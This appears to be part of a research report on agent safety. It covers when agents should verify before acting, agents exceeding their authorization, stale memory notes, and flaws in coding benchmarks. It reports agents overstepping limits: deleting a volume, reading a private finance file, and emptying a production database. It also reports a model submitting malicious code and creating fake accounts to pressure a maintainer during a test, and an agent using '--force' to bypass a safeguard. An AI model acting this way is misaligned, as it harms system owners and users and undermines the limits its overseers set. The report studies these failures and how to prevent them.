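| Loss if the belief is wrong | Proceed | Verify, harmless probe | Verify, risky probe | Abstain | Best choice if only the risky probe is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 2.65 | 7.65 | 10 | Proceed |
| 100 | 10 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 10 | Verify |
| 500 | 50 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 10 | Verify |
| 1,000 | 100 | 7.4 | 12.4 | 10 | Abstain |

When the possible loss is 50, the agent is better off acting without checking, because on average the check does more harm than the mistake it would prevent. When the possible loss is 1,000, the agent should leave the system alone. If the chance of damage exceeds about 1.4%, the risky probe isn't worth running at any value of θ.

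A harmless probe can be a better choice than a risky one even if it is much less reliable. Suppose a sandbox test also adds 1 to the loss and can't damage anything, but is right only 80% of the time because the sandbox differs from production. Its expected loss is 3.6 + 0.02θ. When θ is between 45 and about 253, this is lower than the expected loss from proceeding, abstaining or using the risky probe.

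An agent's estimate of the chance of damage can be badly wrong. An agent that puts it at 0.1% when it is really 1% would run the probe with 1,000 at stake, expecting a loss of 7.9. The true expected loss is 12.4, so it should have abstained. In the July accident, the chance of damage was the chance that the address belonged to production. The agent could have checked that by reading a settings file, and would then have known whether the comparison was safe to run.

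### Access and permission

Even a safe probe needs permission. The PocketOS agent could delete the volume, but nobody had asked it to delete anything. If the volume really had been used only for staging, the agent would have done less damage, but it would still have exceeded its authority.

Researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill measured how often agents exceed what their users have authorized (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, October 2026). They turned 44 documented cases into 286 tasks, each with criteria for success and a list of actions that were out of bounds. They left those actions possible in the test environment, because being able to delete a file doesn't give an agent permission to delete it. Agents could ask a simulated user questions.

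Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, which covered four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across these combinations. Overall, it was almost the same with more reasoning (19.1%) as with less (19.3%). Completing the task did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authority, since 19.1% of completed runs included an unauthorized action.

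Agents probably overstep less often in ordinary work than Zhang and colleagues conclude. They say a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one, but every task they tested derives from a case where an agent had already overstepped, and each puts some pressure on the agent to do so again. On the other hand, they counted only the actions on their lists and would have missed any others.

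Some agents overstepped just by reading. In one task, the user asked for a quarterly target that was in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash listed the running processes and environment variables, searched the user's home directory and read a private finance file there. It then ran out of steps. This may have looked like careful checking to the agent, so an instruction to verify everything needs a limit on where the agent may look.

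Agents asked the user something before finishing the task in only 31.8% of runs. They exceeded their authority in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. It doesn't prove that asking helped, because agents may ask more often when a limit is easy to see.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found that it also matters whether the prompt states what the agent may do. With such a statement, Claude Code took no unauthorized actions in a set of matched scenarios. Without it, the rate was 17.1%. They suggest that agents respond to the wording of the statement instead of working out the limits from the task. A benchmark prompt that spells out the limits therefore hides this weakness. Users, however, can benefit from adding a line such as "You may read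 the production database but not change it", which takes seconds to write.

The harness may matter too. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that in the same experiments agents took far fewer unrequested actions in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, than in more permissive products such as Claude Code and Codex CLI. Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenHands, but they gave the agents in every harness a way to ask the user, and the three harnesses differed by less than two points. Whether the agent asks the user may therefore explain much of the earlier difference.

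### When the agent has the right facts

An agent with correct beliefs may still behave badly, and the remedies so far do not account for this. For example, in July 2026, during a test of its hacking ability at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

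Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation. They paused the session just before the model submitted the code and edited the summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's scope. But the rate of attack didn't fall when it resumed the task, and even with all 16 additions it attacked in every run.

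The questions and the attacks took place in separate runs, so the answers don't prove that the model had the correct belief in mind while attacking. In its reasoning during attacks, it often described the maintainer as simulated, on poor grounds. Either way, supplying the right facts didn't change what it did. An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. That fits Qu and colleagues' result, but a rule that fails 12% of the time can't be the only protection for a production database.

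Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks for special caution before potentially destructive actions, and says that waiting for a person's confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. Because waiting slows the work, the constitution also encourages Claude to make its choices clear and reversible and to find other useful work in the meantime. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to minimize side effects that the user or developer might not endorse, prefer easily reversible approaches, and report the side effects of their actions.

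Either rule would have prevented the PocketOS accident if the agent had followed it, but both depend on the agent recognizing that an action is destructive. The July agent might have followed both and still run the comparison, because the comparison seemed to involve only reading.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

Some protections work even if the model is wrong about the system or ignores its instructions. The table gives a judgment of how each would have affected the three accidents.

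| Protection | PocketOS | July database | September files | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials limited to what the task needs | Would have blocked the deletion | Would have blocked the reset | Would have protected the live files | None until the task needs more access |
| A recent backup in a separate place | Would have limited the loss | Would have limited the loss | Would have limited the loss | Time to make the copy, and to restore it |
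| A delay before deletion becomes final | Would have allowed an undo | Would not have helped unless it covered dropped tables | Would have helped only if it covered deletions by scripts | Almost none |
| Approval by a person | Depends on whether the request named production | Depends on whether the person knew what the option did | Depends on whether the request listed the link targets | A wait for every request |

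Limited credentials are the strongest of these. With a read-only account, an agent can investigate a production database freely, and a mistaken attempt to drop a table returns an error. The account should also exclude private tables and limit how long queries can run, because an agent with read-only access can still expose secrets or put a heavy load on the database. Operators also need to revoke old credentials, since the PocketOS agent used an old token from a file. Railway now offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, which Abdelwahab says makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That may be true of the connection itself, but it wouldn't stop another agent from using an old token as the PocketOS agent did.

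A snapshot, a copy of the system's state at one moment, protects only what existed when someone took it. Restoring it also discards later changes, such as new customer bookings. The agent's credentials must not allow it to delete the snapshot, or a single mistake could destroy both the live data and the snapshot.

Railway (2026) also announced on May 1 that volumes deleted through its API would be recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through the dashboard already were. This hardly slows anyone down, and it would have reduced the PocketOS accident to a short outage. It only helps if someone notices the deletion within those two days. Crane noticed almost immediately, but the owner of a rarely used archive might not notice in time.

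Tools can also check the agent's belief when it acts. Madden, who writes for Prisma's maker and so has a product to promote, describes how Prisma 8 does this. Each planned change to a database includes the version the database should be at, and the tool stops with an error if the live database doesn't match. This would catch many connections to the wrong database, though not when test and production are at the same version. Prisma 8 also compares versions without a shadow database, so the July mistake can't recur in the same form. But Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop an agent with full credentials from connecting to the database directly.

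Warnings are much weaker safeguards, and some make matters worse. Madden gives the example of an error message with the instruction "Use --force to run this command without user interaction". An agent trying to make the command succeed can follow that instruction to bypass the safeguard.

### How much speed to give up

Human approval slows an agent down the most, so it matters where the harness requires it. Suppose each approval takes ten minutes. Mallett reported a 30-hour outage at PocketOS, or 1,800 minutes. Counting only time, and assuming the reviewer would catch the mistake, requiring approval for every volume deletion is worthwhile if more than one deletion in 180 would otherwise cause a similar outage. Requiring it for edits to a file that Git can restore in two minutes would always waste time, because the wait is longer than the repair.

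Too many approval requests also make approval less effective, because people who confirm dozens of harmless commands stop reading them. Zhang and colleagues' simulated user never tired of questions, so their results don't show how well frequent asking would work with a real user.

The content of an approval request matters as much as its timing. A person would probably have approved `prisma migrate diff` or the cleanup of a folder called "mirror", because both requests would have described the action as the agent misunderstood it. The harness should itself look up and show the name of the database, whether it serves production, the number of files affected, and any that lie outside the expected folder. A request to delete 55,550 files, most of them outside the mirror, would have been hard to approve by accident.

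Railway's staged changes suggest how to get most of the protection with few interruptions. The dashboard collects changes to a project and applies none until someone has had the chance to review the whole list. An agent could similarly read production through a limited account, try its changes in a copy, and ask once before applying them. If the live system has changed since the agent prepared the list, the harness should discard the approval and have the agent check again.

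## Keeping saved notes in step with a changing system

An agent that has probed a live system has good reason to save the result, so it doesn't have to probe again next time. Each Claude Code session, for example, begins with a fresh context window, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Knowledge carries over through CLAUDE.md files, which people write, and through notes that Claude writes itself. In *When Nothing Announces the Change*, Ren and Zhang (2026) had an agent repeat tasks in simulated apps. Saved notes cut the cost of each success by 60%, as long as the apps hadn't changed.

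A saved note is weaker evidence than a fresh reading because it can contain any error in the original reading and can also be out of date. Ren and Zhang give the example of an agent that repays a user's friend through Venmo, a payment app. The agent looks up the friend's phone number, finds the matching account and saves it. The number later passes to somebody else, and the agent isn't notified. The next time the user asks, the note still matches the request, so the agent skips the lookup and pays a stranger.

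Undoing a change can cause the same problem. When a developer reverts a commit, Git restores the old code, but the agent's notes about the reverted code stay in place. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes linking the notes to the code as an open problem.

### The gap between checking and acting

Security researchers use the term "time-of-check to time-of-use problem" for a program that checks a condition and acts on the result after the condition has changed. The gap between check and action can last weeks when an agent relies on a saved note, but the problem can also occur within a single session. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that 56 of 66 ordinary agent tasks were open to it. In these tasks, the agent reads something such as a calendar and later acts as if it were unchanged. Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans only reduced the number of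 vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Combining the check and the action in one tool call shortened the gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer had to reason in between.

An agent can't combine the two calls if it needs to think about the result of the first before making the second. The service can still protect it by refusing a write when the state no longer matches what the agent read. Prisma 8's version check works this way. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* found only two papers on agents acting on state that has changed since they read it.

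A colleague's edit or a switch to another Git branch can make what an agent has read out of date. Rapoport (2026), in *When your coding agent acts on a fact that has already changed*, tested this in August for Backslash Security, a company that sells protection for coding agents. Claude Code read a configuration file. Rapoport then changed the configuration without telling the agent and asked for a routine action that depended on it. Each model did each task 12 times.

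| What changed | What the agent did with the old value | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login checks switched on | Wrote production settings with them off | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Secret key replaced after a leak | Put the old key in a deployment script | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Database moved to a new address | Wrote the old address into the code | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Cleanup script now pointed at production | Emptied the production database | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

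Claude Code prevents part of this problem by blocking an agent from overwriting a file that has changed since the agent read it. That check didn't apply here because the agent read a value in one file and wrote it into another, or ran a script that read the changed file.

Rereading the file just before acting did work. In the other seven cleanup runs, Opus 5 reread the configuration and stopped because the file now named production. In eight runs, Sonnet 5 avoided the old key by writing a script that reads the key at run time, so there was no saved value to become outdated.

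A vendor ran this experiment, using scenarios built to produce the error and text files instead of databases, so the rates don't show how often such accidents happen in real work. But matched runs without the change never produced a wrong value, so the change seems to have caused the errors.

Models are also poor at judging when a reading is old enough to need repeating. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, collected conversations in which people clearly preferred either a new tool call or an immediate answer. They varied the delay before the last question, in scenarios ranging from stock prices to published regulations. Without timestamps, models scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and with them none scored above 65%. A timestamp on a note is therefore useful mainly to a harness or a person who acts on it.

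### Knowing that a note is stale

Sometimes the agent does receive evidence of a change, but the evidence never mentions the old note. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, a benchmark from May, built 400 scenarios of this kind. In one, a user says that they cycle to work and mentions in a much later conversation that they have broken a leg. The researchers buried both conversations in a history of up to 150,000 tokens, then asked three kinds of question:

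- **Direct:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **Misleading:** since the user rides every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **Practical:** can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The table averages the results over changes to the remembered fact itself and changes to something it depended on, as in the cycling example.

| System | Direct | Misleading | Practical | Overall |
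|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| CUPMEM, with GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ordinary models, usually recognized an outdated memory when asked about it directly, but it still went along with most questions that assumed the memory was true. A coding agent could fail in the same way if a user asked it to "remove the retry code, since `fetch` waits 30 seconds", even though it had just seen that the wait was 10 seconds.

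Better retrieval alone would not fix this. Chao and colleagues found that LightMem, a memory system, retrieved the newer evidence for 77.5% of the direct and misleading questions. Even when it had that evidence, it failed 99% of the misleading questions. LightMem had usually kept the old and new entries side by side without resolving the conflict.

CUPMEM, the researchers' prototype, makes that decision when new information arrives. It marks each affected memory as current, stale or unknown, and only current memories can support an answer. This raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the gain coming from the direct and misleading questions. On practical requests, GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM still did much worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro without a memory system.

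STALE uses conversations about everyday life, so its percentages may not carry over to notes about software. It also always supplies evidence of the change. In the Venmo case the agent received no such evidence, so even an agent with a perfect score on STALE would not have saved the payment.

### Which notes agents choose to check

An agent with many notes can't recheck all of them before every action. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (August 2026), Nakayashiki gave agents six one-line notes from earlier sessions at a fictional software company. Each note linked to the record behind it, but the agent could open only two records.

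One note reported that promotional pricing had brought in 31% more new accounts but that renewals had fallen by 12 points, and it advised against repeating the promotion. In some runs, a newer record overrode the note with a later analysis, which found that the fall in renewals was an error and approved discounts as a response to price competition. Nobody had updated the note, but an agent that opened the note's record would also have seen the correction. The agent chose its two checks on day 76 and had to respond to a competitor's second price cut on day 79.

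Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI opened the record behind the pricing note in 20.1% of runs, compared with the 33.3% expected from choosing two notes at random. They opened it in 66.9% of runs when Nakayashiki replaced the note's warning with neutral text. An earlier study by Nakayashiki found that agents mostly check the notes that support their current plan. In one run of the newer study, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned to send messages encouraging new customers to use the product, and it checked the notes on messaging and onboarding.

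When the newer record existed, the agents followed the outdated note in 77.3% of runs. The figure was 74.7% both in a repeat with new wording and in a second scenario about choosing a supplier. The agents failed almost entirely because of what they chose to check. In the main experiment, all 32 agents that opened the record made the decision it supported, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't open it. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks to open that record for the agent, the number of correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

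That intervention requires knowing which note is stale, but a general instruction to "prefer inherited memories that state a limit or prohibition" on one of the options worked just as well. In a version with three such notes, the instruction raised correct decisions from 16 of 150 to all 150. Showing the date of each note's latest record made no clear difference, perhaps because a date indicates that something changed but not whether the change matters.

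The instruction may work less well elsewhere, because the stale note always ruled out the option that the situation made most tempting. The agents' mistakes are also partly understandable, since they had to choose their checks before the second price cut. With four checks instead of two, they opened the right record in 88.7% of runs. Still, there is a good reason to give warnings priority. An agent that obeys a note such as "the test server is broken, don't use it" will never find out that someone has repaired the server. If a note recommends a broken command, the agent at least gets an error when it runs the command.

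### Derivation certificates

Ren and Zhang, writing in November 2026, attach a test to each note so that the harness can check it whenever the agent wants to use it. The method has four steps:

1. **Save the answer with its premises.** The note contains the original request, the answer or the target of an action, and a certificate. The certificate is a list of read-only probes and the value that each returned at the time. In the Venmo case, it records which contact and email address the phone number led to. For an answer taken from a document, it holds a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone edits it.
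2. **Test the note against itself.** The harness checks that the saved answer follows from the saved values. This takes no calls to the live system, and it rejected the false notes that the researchers planted in all 16 runs.
3. **Run the probes again.** The note passes only if every probe returns its saved value. The harness does this without calling the model.
4. **Reuse the note or solve the task afresh.** If the note passes and the task is a question, the harness returns the saved answer. If the task is an action, the agent still has to carry it out, because last month's payment doesn't settle this month's debt. If the note fails, the agent solves the task from scratch and saves a new certificate if it succeeds.

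Whether this is worthwhile depends on the same comparison as any other check. If p is the probability that the note still holds, verifying it uses an average of C(verify) + p × C(reuse) + (1 − p) × C(solve) in resources. That is less than always solving afresh when C(verify) < p × (C(solve) − C(reuse)). Trusting the note without checking it uses C(reuse) and adds an average loss of (1 − p) × L, where L is the loss from acting on a stale note.

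Suppose solving a task takes 100 units of effort, reusing a confirmed note takes 20 and running the probes takes 8. Verifying the note first then beats solving the task afresh if the note has more than a 10% chance of still holding. If that chance is 90%, verifying the note and then doing the task takes 36 units on average, and trusting the note unchecked is better only when L, the added loss from acting on a stale note, is below 160.

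The system checks every note before using it. One version keeps a certificate only if building it takes less than 75% of the work of solving the task. Otherwise, the agent solves the task afresh each time, which makes sense for a question such as the total of a whole ledger, where checking every entry takes about as much work as adding them up.

In the main test, Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, attempted each of 700 tasks six times. The test had one version in which nothing changed and another in which the researchers altered the data after the third run so that the correct answer or target was different. The results below come from the last three runs. Cost combines calls to the apps, calls to the model and tokens.

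| Method | Solved, nothing changed | Solved after the change | Cost per success after the change | Actions on a wrong target after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 72.4% | 68.9% | 219 | 1 of 849 |
| Notes without checks | 83.4% | 18.4% | 379 | 143 of 849 |
| Notes with certificates | 80.7% | 70.6% | 163 | 1 of 849 |

This is close to the worst case for unchecked notes, because the change always affected the fact the agent had saved. Compared with using no notes, which is a fairer test, certificates raised success only slightly, and their main benefit was a 26% lower cost. They also added little to the cost when nothing changed (87 per success, against 83 for unchecked notes).

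When the researchers altered only unrelated records, none of 3,271 certificate checks wrongly rejected a note. In a test with changes at irregular times, agents whose notes expired at a fixed age of two to four runs succeeded in 66–70% of runs after a change. Agents using a version of the certificates that also showed them what had changed succeeded in 89%, at a lower cost.

A certificate protects only against the changes its probes can detect. For the question "which song has the most plays?", the certificate covered the list of songs and the play counts of the top three. When the researchers moved a lower-ranked item to the top in 18 tasks, certificates like this one missed every change. Checking all the items caught them all, but took about 28 calls instead of 9.

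Someone also has to write the probes, which the researchers did by hand for the main test. On 87 unfamiliar tasks, the model wrote its own and produced usable certificates for 54. It then solved about as many tasks after the change as an agent without notes (55.9% against 55.2%), at 23% lower cost, but 3 of 37 outdated certificates wrongly passed. The simulation also left out changes made by other people while the agent was working, so it doesn't show how well certificates handle changes that occur between the check and the action.

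### Note checking in coding products

GitHub's Copilot already uses a simpler form of this idea. GitHub (2026) describes notes that contain a fact, the reason for saving it and citations to specific lines of code. In its example, a project gives its API version in three files, and the note records that all three must match, with the file and line number of each. Before using the note, the agent opens the cited lines on the current branch. If they contradict the note, the agent's instructions encourage it to save a corrected version. If they support the note, the agent can save it again with a new date.

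GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced in March that individual subscribers would get the feature automatically. According to GitHub's documentation, the system deletes a note after 28 days without use. Some notes come from proposed changes that nobody merged, and the check is supposed to keep these notes from affecting work on code that doesn't support them.

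GitHub planted false notes with irrelevant or nonexistent citations and reports that agents consistently caught them. In a live trial, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had notes, compared with 83% when it didn't. This is good evidence that the whole system helps, but it doesn't show how much the checks contribute, because no group of developers had notes without checks.

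Citations have the same weakness as the certificates for the top three songs. If a developer adds the API version to a fourth file, all three cited lines still support the note, and an agent that relies on it will miss the new file. Matching lines also can't show that the versions *must* match. Many useful facts have no line of code to cite, including users' preferences, which Copilot checks only with its own "best judgment".

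Claude Code may rely more on age. According to an unofficial guide by brewpirate, it adds a warning to notes more than a day old that their claims may be outdated. Nakayashiki's result with dates suggests that such a warning will do little to direct an agent to the right note, though it might make the agent more careful with a note it has already opened.

Some research designs check for changes throughout a session. *ContextSniper* (2026) updates an agent's record of the code after each action, then compares it with the actual files when the user sends a new prompt, which catches edits made outside the agent's tools. *MemTrace* (2026) links each completed piece of work to the files, functions and tests involved and checks those links before reusing the work. The comparison has to include uncommitted edits. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a note can pass a check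 against the latest commit when it is already wrong for the files on disk.

### A model note

An agent can get much of this benefit with an ordinary text file. *Executable Code Knowledge* (2026) observes that a rule in a Markdown file may name a command for checking the code but normally has no link to its source and no record of whether it still holds. A good note supplies both. Suppose the library in the timeout case is called `reportclient`. After reading the installed default, the agent could save this:

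| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The signature of `reportclient.fetch` gives a default timeout of 10 seconds |
| Source | The installed package, read with the nightly job's own interpreter |
| Date | December 3, 2026, 14:20 UTC |
| Version | `reportclient` 2.4.1 |
| Command to recheck | `/srv/reports/venv/bin/python -c "import inspect, reportclient as r; print(r.__version__, inspect.signature(r.fetch))"` |
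| Expected output | `2.4.1 (url, timeout=10)` |

The claim covers only what the agent saw. Writing "`fetch` stops waiting after 10 seconds" would go too far, since a configuration file may override the value in the signature. "Always set a timeout" would turn the observation into a rule, and a later agent couldn't tell when the rule no longer applied. The full path to the interpreter keeps the agent from checking a different Python installation by mistake.

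The agent should run the command just before it edits the job, because someone could upgrade the package in the hours after a check at the start of the session. If the output matches, the agent can use the note. If only the version differs, the default still holds and the agent should update the version in the note. If the timeout differs, the agent should replace the claim and reconsider any plan based on the old one. If the command returns an error or an empty result, the default is unknown.

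A saved command is also code that a later agent will run, perhaps without much thought. The command should only read data, and the agent should inspect it before running it if other people can edit the notes. When Ren and Zhang let a model write its own probes, they allowed only read operations and logins, stopped any probe after 15 seconds and rejected any that changed the data.

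## Measuring whether an agent checks its beliefs

Someone who has given an agent good notes, safe probes and clear instructions still has to find out whether it uses them. The best-known benchmarks for coding agents can't show this, because they score only the result.

### What a pass shows

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from issues (bug reports and requests) that developers resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of an issue and the repository as it was before the fix, and has to change the code. Two sets of hidden tests then decide the score, one that fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and one that already passes and should still pass afterwards. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that engineers screened for OpenAI in 2024.

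Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work, such as administering a server or processing data. Each task gives the agent an instruction and a container to work in, and tests check the container's final state.

Neither score measures how the agent decided what to do. If a benchmark included the timeout case, an agent that printed the installed default and then set a 60-second timeout would pass, and so would an agent that sets 60 seconds everywhere out of habit.

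Checking can even put an agent at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a problem from the web framework Django. The problem's hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the problem, and recalled in its reasoning that Django had added `edit_only` in about version 4.1. An agent that relied only on the issue and the repository would probably have failed.

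### Models that remember the test

That case combines the two reasons OpenAI gave in February 2026 for no longer using SWE-bench Verified. The first reason was flawed tests. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed. Some tests required details missing from the issue, such as a function name, and others checked for features nobody had requested.

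The second reason was that models had seen the answers in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word from a file it had not been shown, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one issue and its fix from little more than the task's ID. GPT-5 knew the correct fixes and might have given hints, although a second model checked for that. The published examples show that models can recall answers this way, but not how often they do.

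In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) measured recall by giving ten models the text of an issue and the name of the repository, without access to the code, and asking for the path of the file that needed fixing. They repeated the test on issues the models were less likely to have memorized to see how much of the result came from general skill.

| Source of the issues | o3 | Average of ten models |
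|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 67% |
| The rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 64% |
| Newer issues from the same repositories | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular Python repositories | 55% | 50% |

These figures come from the paper's chart, which differs by a few points from its text, where the highest score on the other repositories is 53%. Some issues include the file's path, but o3 still scored 70% on the Verified issues that don't.

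A correct path doesn't prove that the model remembered the issue, because anyone who knows a project well can often guess where a bug is. The drop between the chart's rows is better evidence of memory. Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember both the individual problems and the 12 repositories. The chart gives more support for memory of the problems than of the repositories, since newer issues from the same repositories were as hard as issues from elsewhere.

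An agent that remembers where a file is isn't cheating, and such memory can be useful in real work. But a company can't assume that the agent will navigate private code equally well.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a familiar repository is made to look unfamiliar. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, changed the order of definitions, and rewrote the code near the bug, all without changing how the software behaved. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`.

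The share of problems solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. GPT-5.4 mini went from 46.8% to 35.6%. In the three models that the researchers tested with each change separately, renaming alone lowered the share by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue made almost no difference. In the two models whose behavior they analyzed, more than 80% of the additional actions were used to explore the repository. On one Django problem, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

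Misleading names would slow down a newcomer too, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with memory. To test for this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 issues that were newer than GPT-5.4 mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. This is reassuring, but the evidence is weak because so few solved problems leave little room for a fall. The method is still useful to evaluators because it weakens the agent's memory without changing the running system.

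### What replaced SWE-bench Verified

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But in July, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, others let incomplete fixes pass, and some prompts left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behavior.

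The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that OpenAI named no successor. Developers now quote several benchmarks side by side. Daniel Vaughan's *GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI* (2026) lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores of 57.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1.

These benchmarks differ in how much they force an agent to observe its environment. In Terminal-Bench, the agent has to look when a fact exists only in the container, such as a log entry, but it can do other steps from its memory of common commands. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the agent can learn the rules only by acting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% there. This is strong evidence that the model can learn from what it observes, but little evidence of how it handles knowledge conflicts, because the games have no manual and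 the model has no memory of them to contradict what it sees.

Two smaller benchmarks come closer to measuring whether agents check their beliefs. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes tasks with misleading issue descriptions, which test whether agents rely on evidence from the code rather than a plausible but wrong explanation. SWE-Explore scores how well agents find relevant code. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*, general coding agents usually found the right file but covered only 14% to 19% of the relevant lines.

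### A complete solution in the working directory

Even when an agent looks in the right place, it may not use what it finds. In April 2026, *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues) tested this by placing a complete, correct solution where the agent was likely to come across it. In Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, the solution was a file called `solution.sh` in the working directory. In AppWorld, it was a command listed in the help text and described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

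Each agent attempted every task ten times. An attempt counted as a discovery if the file name or the command appeared in the output of something the agent ran. It counted as an interaction if the agent then ran any command that mentioned the solution, whether to read it or to execute it. To estimate how often at least one of k attempts would include an interaction, the researchers averaged this quantity over all tasks:

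interaction@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts, c is the number that included an interaction, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If 3 of 10 attempts included one, interaction@1 is 0.3 and interaction@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The same formula gives discovery@k. The table shows the range across three models for a single attempt.

| Benchmark | Discovered the solution | Interacted with it |
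|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, solved 55.9% of Terminal-Bench tasks with the solution available and 44.5% without it. On the other two benchmarks, where it rarely opened the solution, it gained less than three percentage points. The file's name made little difference. On SWE-bench, agents opened a file called `SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md` in 7.0% of attempts and one called `SOLUTION.sh` in 8.4%.

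Engländer and colleagues then varied the agent's tools, reasoning, prompt and training.

On SWE-bench, adding a file editor to a plain command line made interaction less likely in all four combinations of model and harness. The editor roughly halved the interaction rate for both models in one harness (from 16.0% to 8.4% for gpt-oss-120b) and reduced it less in the other. The researchers suspect that an agent with an editor goes straight to editing instead of looking around first.

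Raising gpt-oss-120b from low to high reasoning effort increased interaction from 11% to 37% on Terminal-Bench and from 0.8% to 17.4% on SWE-bench. In AppWorld, interaction stayed below 1% at every effort level.

**Prompts.** Telling the agent to investigate every file it discovered raised interaction on Terminal-Bench from 23% to 37%. It also raised success on the ordinary benchmark, with no solution present, from 40.0% to 44.5%. The main Terminal-Bench results already include this instruction, so they are close to the agents' best performance.

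The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader mix of terminal tasks. On AppWorld, the AppWorld-trained model solved more tasks per attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but interacted with the solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). Specialized training didn't always reduce interaction. On SWE-bench, a model trained on similar tasks interacted more often than the terminal-trained model. Three attempts to train agents to use unexpected information failed, including one that removed files during a task and put them back later.

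The paper concludes that the settings that make agents most curious also give the best results on the ordinary benchmarks. That holds for the prompts but not for the tools. The editor reduced interaction but raised success, so a developer who chose tools by pass rate would get an agent that overlooks more.

### Caution, honesty or inattention

An agent has good reasons not to use an unexplained file called `solution.sh`. The file could contain malicious code, or it might be an answer key that someone left behind by mistake, in which case copying it would be a form of cheating. The help text in AppWorld could likewise be a prompt injection.

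These concerns rarely seem to explain what the agents did. Engländer and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning in attempts where the agent saw the solution and left it alone. They found no case where an agent suspected a trap. Agents wrote that they preferred their own approach in at most 4.9% of these attempts. On SWE-bench, the reasoning didn't mention the solution in more than 96% of them. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned it without following up in 45% of them, so some agents noticed the file without recognizing that it mattered.

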